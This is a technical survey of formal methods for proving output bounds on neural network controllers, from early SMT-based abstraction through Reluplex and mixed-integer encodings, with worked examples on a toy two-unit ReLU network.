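# Proved Output Bounds for Neural Network Controllers over a Chosen Operating Region

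## Controllers, operating regions and the two kinds of invariant

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the measured state of a physical system and returns a command, such as an acceleration, a steering angle or a motor torque. Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it with equations for how its state changes under a given command. The controller and plant form a closed loop, because each command changes the state the controller reads next. Engineers often train the network by reinforcement learning or by having it copy a slower conventional controller. Neither method by itself limits the command in states not visited during training.

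Proved output bounds supply such a limit. They are two numbers that the command provably stays between for every state in a chosen region, and they come from analyzing the network's weights, not from trials. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) noted that an out-of-range command can lock a robotic arm or drive a car's throttle past its rated limit. They wanted to find such errors at design time because a monitor that checks commands at runtime adds overhead and may leave no graceful way to recover.

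Adaptive cruise control is a familiar example and a standard benchmark. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used in a yearly competition of verification tools, in which a car should hold a set speed of 30 while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The plant's state is six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The network takes five inputs: the set speed, a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. Five layers of 20 neurons turn these into one output, an acceleration command c, which the controller updates every 0.1 seconds. The car follows the command with a lag. Its acceleration a changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is its speed and the last term is air drag. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats the step from state to network inputs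 as a fixed first layer, which makes the controller a function of the plant's state alone.

An engineer can bound a controller's output simply by clipping the command. In the competition's navigation benchmark, the network ends in a tanh function, which keeps both commands between −1 and 1 for any input, so that bound needs hardly any proof. The bounds worth proving are tighter and cover smaller regions. One example is that the cruise controller never commands positive acceleration when the gap is short and the lead car is slower.

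### The network as a function over a region

The most common building block in this field is the ReLU, the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network with k hidden layers takes the state x and computes

z₀ = x,  zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k,  F(x) = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁.

The matrices Wᵢ and vectors bᵢ hold the trained weights, and the ReLU acts on each component separately. Dutta and colleagues also put a ReLU on the output. Because a ReLU output can't be negative, a controller that must command braking as well as acceleration needs either a linear last layer, as here, or a constant subtracted afterwards. Either way, F is continuous and piecewise linear. Among inputs that activate the same units, it is a linear function plus a constant.

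The operating region P is the set of states for which someone wants a guarantee. It is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The initial states in the cruise control benchmark form a box: the lead car's position is between 90 and 110 and its speed between 32 and 32.2, the following car's position is between 10 and 11 and its speed between 30 and 30.2, and both accelerations are zero. More generally, P is a polyhedron, the set of all x that satisfy linear inequalities Ax ≤ d. The benchmark's safety rule requires the distance between the cars to be at least 10 + 1.4v. This inequality combines two positions and a speed, so the states that satisfy it form a polyhedron rather than a box.

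An output invariant is then a proved statement of the form

for all x in P, l ≤ F(x) ≤ u.

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the main difficulties. Let F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), and let P be the interval [−1, 1]. In the layered notation, the first layer has weights 1 and 1 with offsets 1 and 0, and the output layer has weights 1 and −1. For x between −1 and 0, the second unit is off, so F(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For x between 0 and 1, both units are on, so F(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The range of F on P is therefore [0, 1], and the tightest output invariant is "for all x in [−1, 1], 0 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1".

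### Two senses of "invariant"

In control theory, "invariant" usually refers to states, not commands. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) defines a forward invariant set as a set of states such that every trajectory that starts inside it remains inside for all future time. If the set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts in it stays safe. An output invariant is weaker because it describes only the network's output, not how the plant's state evolves.

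An output invariant can hold whether or not the region is forward invariant, as two toy plants with the same network show. Let the region be [−1, 1] and the command be c = F(x), where F is the two-unit network above. Suppose first that the next state is x + c. From x = 0.5 the command is 1 and the next state is 1.5, so the region is not forward invariant. Now suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.4c. With x in [−1, 1] and c in [0, 1], the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.9, so a loop that starts in the region never leaves it.

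Program verification uses "invariant" in a third sense, close to the control theorist's. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) define an invariant as any statement that is true in every state the system can reach. To prove one, they look for an inductive invariant, which must hold in all starting states, hold after any step from a state where it held before, and imply safety. Their example is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one each step and returns to 0 after 3. The statement 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive. The statement 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 is also true of every reachable state, but it is not inductive, because the induction must consider 10, which the counter never reaches, and a step from 10 would lead to 11. A set that meets the second condition is a forward invariant set.

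Song and colleagues turn the question about states into one about outputs by treating controller and plant together as one function S from the current state to the next. They use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that S(X) ⊆ X for a box X. This is an output invariant of the whole loop, with the same box as both the region and the bound. The inclusion covers the state only at the sampling instants. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) covers the time between them by computing a second set, the "tube" of all states the plant passes through before the next command.

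A forward invariant region for cruise control has to limit the gap between the cars and their speeds rather than their absolute positions, because a car that keeps moving eventually leaves any box of positions. The competition's cruise control task requires less than forward invariance. The lead car suddenly brakes, with a command of −2, and the tool must show that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds. CORA, one of the competing tools, proved this for every starting state in the task's initial box in about 3.2 seconds of computation time. The proof covers only those five seconds, and a guarantee with no time limit needs an inductive argument.

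A set is controlled forward invariant if some choice of commands keeps the state inside it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates and solvers check them. Some of its tasks involve sets of this kind, and in others the controller is already fixed.

### Why testing proves neither

Both kinds of invariant begin with "for all", and a region of real numbers has infinitely many points. Add to the two-unit network the term

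2000·[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)].

This is a spike of height 1 and width 0.001, and zero everywhere else. Testing the new network at −1, −0.999, −0.998 and so on up to 1 takes 2,001 tests, and every output lies in [0, 1]. But at x = 0.5005 the output is 2. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Grid tests can prove the bound only when combined with another fact about the network, such as a limit on how steeply its output can rise.

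Simulation falls further short of proof for a forward invariant set, since it samples starting states and also stops after finitely many steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between verification and falsification, which is the search for an input that breaks the specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. Even a simulation that violates the specification does not quite prove a violation, because the simulator solves the plant's equations approximately. When a random simulation run in CORA violates the specification, the tool recomputes that run with sets that enclose the error before it reports a violation.

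### Over-approximation, soundness and completeness

The usual alternative to checking every point is to compute with sets. An over-approximation is a set that contains every value that can occur, and perhaps some that cannot. The simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the formula with an interval and combines the endpoints to find the smallest and largest possible results. For the two-unit network, x in [−1, 1] puts x + 1 in [0, 2], so ReLU(x+1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds their difference by [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range.

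The upper end would require both ReLU(x+1) = 2, which happens only at x = 1, and ReLU(x) = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0. The calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it with 2x − x on [0, 1], which has the same computed and true ranges as the example here. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses 3x − x on [−1, 1], where intervals give [−4, 4] but the true range is [−2, 2].

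The error can decide whether a proof succeeds. Wang and colleagues give a small network for an unmanned aircraft that computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance x and approach angle y. The goal is to prove that the steering angle stays below 20 for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, which lies in [11, 27], the other computes x + y, which lies in [5, 11], and the output is the first minus the second. Subtracting the intervals gives [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the bound. Subtracting the formulas first gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the bound holds.

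*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval arithmetic on the steering network is sound but incomplete. Szász and colleagues observe that testing is complete but unsound. A procedure that searches for a counterexample and declares the property true when it finds none will never reject a true property, but it can accept a false one, so passing the test guarantees little.

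A sound but incomplete verifier needs a third result besides "true" and "false". α,β-CROWN returns "unknown" when it can neither prove nor disprove the property, or when it reaches the user's time limit. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller with a certificate is safe under the modelled dynamics, but that a controller without one may also be safe. In the 2026 competition, the simulated runs of a spacecraft-docking controller looked stable, but CORA's over-approximation of the reachable states grew so fast that the tool returned "unknown". Some incompleteness is unavoidable for closed loops, because no algorithm decides exact reachability for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Complete methods exist for the output range of a ReLU network alone, but the computation they require can grow exponentially with the number of units.

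### Slack, solver precision and arithmetic precision

A user of these methods sets several small numbers, and papers often write δ for two that control different things.

The slack δ is the user's limit on how far a reported bound may lie outside the true extreme value. Dutta and colleagues define the problem so that the interval [l, u] must contain every output, the true maximum must be at least u − δ, and the true minimum must be at most l + δ. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound for the two-unit network can be anywhere from 1 to 1.1 and the lower bound anywhere from −0.1 to 0. The interval-arithmetic result [−1, 2] would qualify only if δ were at least 1. A larger slack allows less informative bounds, but they must still contain every output.

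Solver precision, written η here, is a parameter of some programs that decide whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed how to handle formulas with sines, exponentials and differential equations using a solver that returns either "unsatisfiable" or the verdict that a weakened formula, with each constraint relaxed by up to η, has a solution. To prove F(x) ≤ 1.05 for the two-unit network, one asks the solver whether any state in the region has F(x) ≥ 1.05. No such state exists, but with η = 0.1 the weakened constraint is F(x) ≥ 0.95, which x = 0 satisfies, so the solver may fail to confirm a true bound. With η = 0.01 the weakened constraint is F(x) ≥ 1.04, which no state in the region satisfies, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable".

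Such a solver may report a violation that does not exist, but if it reports that there is none, there is none. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) says that solutions "may be spurious", whereas "unsatisfiability carries over to the exact problem". *SOVER* (2026), which checks whether two optimisation problems are equivalent, therefore searches only for violations larger than a margin, which it sets strictly above the solver's precision. Similarly, a solver is sure to confirm a bound that lies δ above the true maximum only if η is smaller than δ.

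Arithmetic precision is the number format in which the verifier or the deployed controller computes. The definitions above treat F as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and that the order of additions can also change a result. They prove that a verifier can bound the exact network correctly and still fail to bound the outputs of the same network on the machine that runs it. This is the more dangerous kind of mismatch because it can make a proved bound false in use. A reported bound with δ = 0.05 may leave enough room for the rounding error, but only a separate analysis of that error can establish this.

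### The bound as a contract

An output invariant has the form of an assume-guarantee contract, a term from software and systems engineering for a guarantee about a component's outputs that holds when its inputs meet a stated condition. In *TRINITY*, Jha (2019) writes the contract for a two-input network with a box on the inputs as the assumption and an interval on the output as the guarantee. In *Sherlock*, a tool for computing such intervals, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues fix the assumption and derive the guarantee by minimising and maximising the output over the inputs that the assumption allows.

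Contracts let an engineer reason about the plant without examining the network's internals. In the earlier example, the plant's next state is 0.5x + 0.4c. The controller's contract assumes x in [−1, 1] and guarantees c in [0, 1]. The plant's contract assumes both ranges and guarantees that the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.9]. This is inside [−1, 1], so the controller's assumption holds again at the next step and, by induction, at every later one. With the interval-arithmetic guarantee, c in [−1, 2], the next state could be as high as 1.3 and the argument fails. An upper bound of 1 + δ on c suffices exactly when 0.5 + 0.4(1 + δ) ≤ 1, which means δ ≤ 0.25, so there is no reason to compute a tighter bound for this plant.

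Even a tight interval for the whole region can still be too crude, because it doesn't record which state produced which command. Zhou and Tripakis show this with their counter, now run by a network whose output is −1 ("count up") at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 ("reset") at 3. The strongest guarantee about the output alone is that it equals −1 or 1, which allows −1 at state 3. That would take the counter to 4, which the real controller never does. They fix this with a guarantee that relates the output to the input: it is −1 when s is at most 2, and 1 when s is 3. For a controller with real-valued inputs, the corresponding step is to cut the region into pieces and prove a separate bound on each.

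The assumption needs as much scrutiny as the guarantee. The network reads measurements, so a bound over P applies only if the measured state lies in P. The argument about the plant also needs the measurement to be close to the true state. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, include sensor quality, delays and environmental conditions among the assumptions that a contract for a learned component should record. They propose that the component report an unknown or degraded status when one of these assumptions fails, so that the rest of the system stops relying on a bound that no longer applies.

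## Before 2017: safety criteria, abstraction and the first solver-based proofs

In the early 2000s, engineers were using neural networks in medicine, industrial process control and defence, but in safety-critical systems they typically limited the networks to giving advice. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, attributed this to the lack of a convincing safety argument. The British defence standard for safety-related software required a safety case, a reasoned justification with objective evidence that the software meets its safety requirements. That evidence comes partly from tests and partly from analysis, but for neural networks engineers had only tests, because training spreads a network's function across its weights in a way nobody could interpret.

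Kurd and Kelly set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for its task, and four criteria support it. G2 is that the network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it. G3 is that its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly. G4 is that it tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside a specified set, either by detecting and suppressing them or by keeping its output safe. G5 is that it creates no hazardous outputs, such as outputs outside a specified set, whatever the quality of the input.

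Kurd and Kelly suggest output bounds as one way to meet G5. This criterion is close to an output invariant but is not limited to an operating region. For example, the unit ReLU(x+1) stays within [0, 2] on the region [−1, 1], but returns 101 if a broken sensor reports 100. A proof can cover that case only if the region includes the faulty readings, or if something rejects them before they reach the network. Dutta and colleagues later named G4 and G5 as the targets of their range analysis. They took G4 to mean robustness to input disturbances, which is narrower than safety for every input outside the specified set.

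Kurd and Kelly tried to build networks that would be easier to analyse. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a constrained network whose behaviour engineers can express in meaningful rules. Their earlier paper, *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), applied a network of this kind to jet engines. The alternative was to prove properties of an ordinary trained network. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits Zakrzewski, in 2001, with the first method for doing this, for networks with one hidden layer. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes Zakrzewski's work as an analysis of a network's accuracy and dates the first algorithmic verification to 2010.

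### Boxes around a smooth curve

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella define a network as safe if its output stays in an interval [l, h] for every input in a box, which is an output invariant. Their test case was a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. It was trained on 141 examples from a simulator, and in all of them the tip stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre. Although this network was a predictor, the same proof would apply to a controller's command.

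Each hidden neuron applied the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with a chain of boxes that encloses it. The curve is steepest at r = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of length p. They cut the axis into cells of width p, which sets how coarse the abstraction is, and gave each cell a box that starts at the curve's height on the left edge and is p/4 tall. With p = 0.5, the box over the cell from 0 to 0.5 runs from 0.5 to 0.625, and the curve reaches 0.622 at the right edge. A single box of height p/4 covers each of the two flat tails.

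Their tool, NEVER, passes the boxes to an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers. Many such solvers divide the work in two. Given "x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0", one part treats the inequalities as true-or-false statements and picks a consistent combination, here x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0. The other part checks whether actual numbers can satisfy that combination. NEVER uses the solver to check whether any input lets the boxed network's output leave [l, h]. If none does, the real network is safe too, because the boxes contain every value it can compute. If the solver finds a small box of inputs that might violate the bound, NEVER runs the real network at the box's midpoint. If the output falls outside [l, h], the violation is real. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and NEVER divides p by a fixed refinement rate and starts again.

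The same method works on the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) over [−1, 1]. The slope of a ReLU is at most 1, so the boxes are p tall. Suppose we want to prove F(x) ≤ 1.1 and start with p = 0.5. For x between 0 and 0.5, the boxes allow ReLU(x+1) to be as high as 1.5 and ReLU(x) as low as 0, so the solver reports a possible output of 1.5. The real output at the midpoint, x = 0.25, is 1, so the counterexample is spurious. Halving p repeatedly lowers the highest possible output to 1.25, 1.125 and then 1.0625, which proves the bound. In general, the boxes allow outputs up to 1 + p, so a proof needs p to be no larger than the gap between the bound and the true maximum of 1. The tightest bound, F(x) ≤ 1, is true but leaves no gap, so the loop would refine forever without proving it.

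Pulina and Tacchella adapted this loop from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying hardware and software. In the original, the spurious counterexample also determines where to refine. On the two-unit network, that would mean shrinking only the boxes that x between 0 and 0.5 can reach. Their tool, NEVER, shrinks every box, so they call their version "counterexample triggered".

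For the robot arm they began with p = 0.5 and a refinement rate of 1.1. NEVER found real inputs that pushed the prediction outside ±0.35, ±0.45 and ±0.55 metres. It proved the bound ±0.575 in 11 rounds and 6.16 seconds, by which point p had shrunk to about 0.19. The looser bound ±0.6 took one round and 0.79 seconds. Starting with a fine abstraction would have been a mistake, as their times for the easy bound ±0.65 make clear:

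| p | Variables in the solver's formula | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) |

The proved bound was 64% wider than desired, although the network had tested well. In cross-validation, which retrains the network without one example and then tests it on that example, the typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123 metres. But the solver found an input for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. That error of 0.31 metres is two and a half times the largest error in cross-validation.

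Inputs like this one were useful for retraining. Pulina and Tacchella added the solver's first spurious counterexample to the training data, with the correct answer from the simulator, and could then prove ±0.4. Adding a second one tightened the bound to ±0.355. In ten trials where they added a random input instead of the first counterexample, the proved bounds ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6. Without a simulator, they used the network's own answer as the label and still proved ±0.45. They had no theory for why this works, and in some cases adding one example made a previously provable bound unprovable, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

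In *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the leading solvers on problems of this type. According to Leofante and colleagues, they also went beyond a single output range to study properties of smaller input regions and the network's sensitivity to input changes. Network size remained the obstacle, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the largest networks in the study had 20 hidden nodes.

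### A cart, a pole and a bounded number of steps

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify the whole closed loop, not just the network's output. At the time, they could find only a few works on the safety of learned controllers. Their plant was the cart-pole, a cart on a rail that must balance a loosely attached pole. Its state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A network with two hidden layers of logistic units takes these four values as input and sets the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds.

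They used bounded model checking, which turns a run of fixed length into one formula. The formula requires the first state to lie in the starting set, each later state to follow from the one before, and the last state to be unsafe. If a solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, no run of that length ends in an unsafe state. The method gives no information about longer runs. For example, the plant's next state could be x + F(x), where F is the two-unit network, with starting states in [−1, −0.5] and any state above 1 unsafe. The checks for one and two steps succeed. But from x = −0.5 the loop goes to 0, then 1, then 2, so the check for three steps fails.

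The solver was iSAT3, a successor to the one used in NEVER, and it accepts exponentials and cosines directly. It keeps an interval for every variable and uses each constraint to narrow the intervals. For example, given h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10], it deduces that h is at least 5 and then that y is at most 8. When narrowing stalls, it splits an interval and tries each part. iSAT3 can't handle differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues gave it the numerical approximation from the simulator used in training, which divides each 20-millisecond step into ten smaller ones. Encoding this took more than 400 constraints. The resulting proofs apply to the simulator's approximation and don't account for the difference between it and the true motion.

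Three solver settings affected the outcome. The first, minimum progress, is the smallest improvement to an interval that iSAT3 will keep. Some limit is necessary: from y = x and x = y/2, with both variables in [0, 1], a solver could halve the intervals forever. But discarding small improvements leaves wider intervals and forces more splitting later, while keeping them can fill the solver with millions of recorded bounds. The second is the minimal splitting width, below which iSAT3 stops dividing an interval. It may then return a small box in which each constraint has a solution but perhaps no single point satisfies them all. This is an inconclusive answer, much like the spurious solutions that a coarse solver precision η allows. (The solver dReal, from the same period, ties such answers to a stated precision.)

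The third setting is the number format. iSAT3 rounds every interval outward so that it never loses a solution. Over many steps, this rounding alone can make the intervals too wide to use, so longer runs needed more digits.

The direct translation failed almost at once. Most of the variables were intermediate results, and iSAT3 often narrowed the same variable repeatedly because it processed the constraints in an unhelpful order. Scheibler and colleagues then added five dedicated functions to the solver, one for the network's action and one for each of the four state variables at the next step, so iSAT3 no longer had to handle the intermediate results. The table gives their times for a simple property about which states the loop can reach from a given starting range, under limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory.

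| Steps | Time covered in the plant | Direct translation | Dedicated functions | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 2.07 s | 0.34 s | standard double |
| 3 | 0.06 s | 660.12 s | 0.40 s | standard double |
| 4 | 0.08 s | out of time | 0.43 s | standard double |
| 10 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 0.70 s | 64 bits |
| 100 | 2 s | out of memory | 5.94 s | 128 bits |
| 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75.32 s | 1,024 bits |

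The 500-step result overstates what the method can do, because this property mostly requires the solver to work forwards from states to commands. A harder property asked whether the loop could reach a particular set of states, so the solver also had to reason backwards from outputs to inputs. The longest run reported for this property was 10 steps, covering a fifth of a second of the system's operation, and the solver took 1.74 seconds to check it with the dedicated functions. Scheibler and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the network's nested exponentials, which make it very hard to deduce inputs from outputs. They concluded that the method could handle only short runs and very basic safety properties, and they turned to Lyapunov's stability theory as a possible way to avoid unrolling the loop.

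Before 2017, verification tools could handle only networks far smaller than those engineers wanted to deploy. Katz and colleagues reported that earlier dedicated tools were limited to a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes, whereas the aircraft collision-avoidance networks they wanted to check had 300 nodes each. Smooth activations caused much of the difficulty, since a solver had to either enclose them in boxes or narrow intervals through exponentials. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a solver can represent it exactly as a choice between two cases, and Reluplex relied on this. Output bounds had also attracted little interest. The 2016 blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* called Pulina and Tacchella's property "a bit boring" and looked for more interesting ones to verify. For a controller, though, an argument about the plant first needs the range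 of the command, and few such arguments were possible while tools could verify only a handful of neurons.

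## 2017 to 2018: exact encodings and output ranges with a chosen slack

In 2017 and 2018, several groups proved output bounds for ReLU networks with hundreds of units without approximating the network. They could do this because a ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant, over each set of inputs that activate the same units, and each such set is a polyhedron. Maximising the output over one of these sets is therefore a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so solving one linear program per pattern and keeping the largest result gives the exact maximum.

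The two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) has four on/off patterns to check on [−1, 1]. The largest output is 1 with only ReLU(x+1) on, 1 with both on and 0 with both off, and no input turns on ReLU(x) alone. The maximum is therefore exactly 1, which NEVER's boxes could approach but not reach. However, a network with 300 units can have too many patterns to check this way, up to 2³⁰⁰ or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

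### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given network meets a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Proving F(x) ≤ u over a region means showing that no input in the region gives an output above u. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly using a short certificate, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most researchers expect that none exists.

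In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, confirming the claim. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the certificate without showing that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead, because a single linear program can then decide the question. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is fixed, however many inputs the network has.

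The other half translates an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs meant to rule out values strictly between 0 and 1, but these allow every value from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance from x to ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The network adds up these distances and subtracts one ReLU per clause. For the clause above, that ReLU is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is zero when the clause is true. With n variables, the output is at most n/2, and it can reach n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. The network has one hidden layer and one output, so maximizing even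 a network this simple over a box is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The problem stays hard even when some slack is allowed. Suppose no assignment satisfies the formula, and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded values make some clause false. If rounding moved that clause's three variables by d₁, d₂ and d₃, its ReLU subtracts at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ from the output, and the sum of the inputs' distances to ½ is at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃ below its maximum. The output is therefore at most n/2 − 1, so any method that always bounds the maximum to within a δ smaller than 1 would also solve 3-SAT. These are worst cases, though, and bounding a trained controller's output may be much easier.

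### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built the solver Reluplex to avoid going through the patterns. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly changes values that break a constraint. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

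Suppose we ask whether the two-unit network can output at least 0.5, and start the search at x = −1, where both units and the output are 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5 and raises the output of ReLU(x+1) to 0.5 to match. That unit's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well, which moves x to −0.5. ReLU(x) is still 0 there, so every constraint holds, and the solver has shown that the network can output 0.5 without considering any on-off cases. Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens the limits on each variable during the search, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

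Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks taking up less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

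One of the ten properties Reluplex checked is a one-sided output invariant, which says that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits in total. For 42 networks, Reluplex also proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It also found an input where a network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulation. None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which would require a model of how both aircraft move.

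Katz and colleagues also gave eight simple queries to general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second and timed out on the rest. Reluplex was fast partly because it rounded numbers, whereas SMT solvers compute exactly. It checked the accumulated error regularly, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

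Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer later built NeuralSAT on the same SMT architecture as Reluplex, and it came second in the 2024 neural network verification competition. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

Gurobi's poor showing did not end interest in general optimisers. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), one optimises a linear goal under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A single variable t, restricted to 0 or 1, is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. Let s be the unit's input and z its output, and choose a large constant M. The constraints, in the form that Dutta and colleagues used, are

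z ≥ s,
z ≤ s + Mt,
z ≥ 0,
z ≤ M(1 − t).

If t = 0, the top two lines force z = s, and z ≥ 0 then allows only s ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If t = 1, the bottom two lines force z = 0, and z ≥ s then allows only s ≤ 0, so the unit is off. In each case, the constant M loosens the constraint that isn't needed. With t = 0 the last line becomes z ≤ M, and with t = 1 the second becomes 0 ≤ s + M. Neither excludes any input as long as s lies between −M and M. In optimisation, this is called a big-M encoding.

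If M is too small, the encoding excludes valid inputs without warning and can "prove" a false bound. With M = 0.5 for both units of the two-unit network, only x = −0.5 satisfies every constraint, and the solver would report a maximum of 0.5 instead of 1. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, require M to exceed the largest possible output of any unit. That isn't quite enough, because M must also cover the most negative input to any unit. For example, a unit whose input ranges from −5 to 1 never outputs more than 1, but M = 2 would exclude every input below −2. Sälzer and Lange point out that a suitable M is certain to exist only if the input region is bounded. For a bounded region, interval arithmetic gives a safe value.

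If M is too large, the encoding stays correct but becomes slow to solve. A MILP solver begins with a relaxation in which t can take any value from 0 to 1, because this leaves an ordinary linear program. The relaxed constraints allow z to be as high as (M + s)/2, so a unit with input 0 could output M/2. The effect on the two-unit network over [−1, 1] is large:

| Constants | Output range that the relaxation allows |
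|---|---|
| M = 1,000 for both units | [−499.5, 500.5] |
| M = 2 for both units | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Exact input limits for each unit | [0, 1] |

The last row replaces M with two limits for each unit, l ≤ s ≤ u, and the constraints with M become z ≤ s − lt and z ≤ u(1 − t). Interval arithmetic puts the input of ReLU(x+1) in [0, 2], so this unit is always on and doesn't need a t. The input of ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], and with these limits the relaxation already gives the true range.

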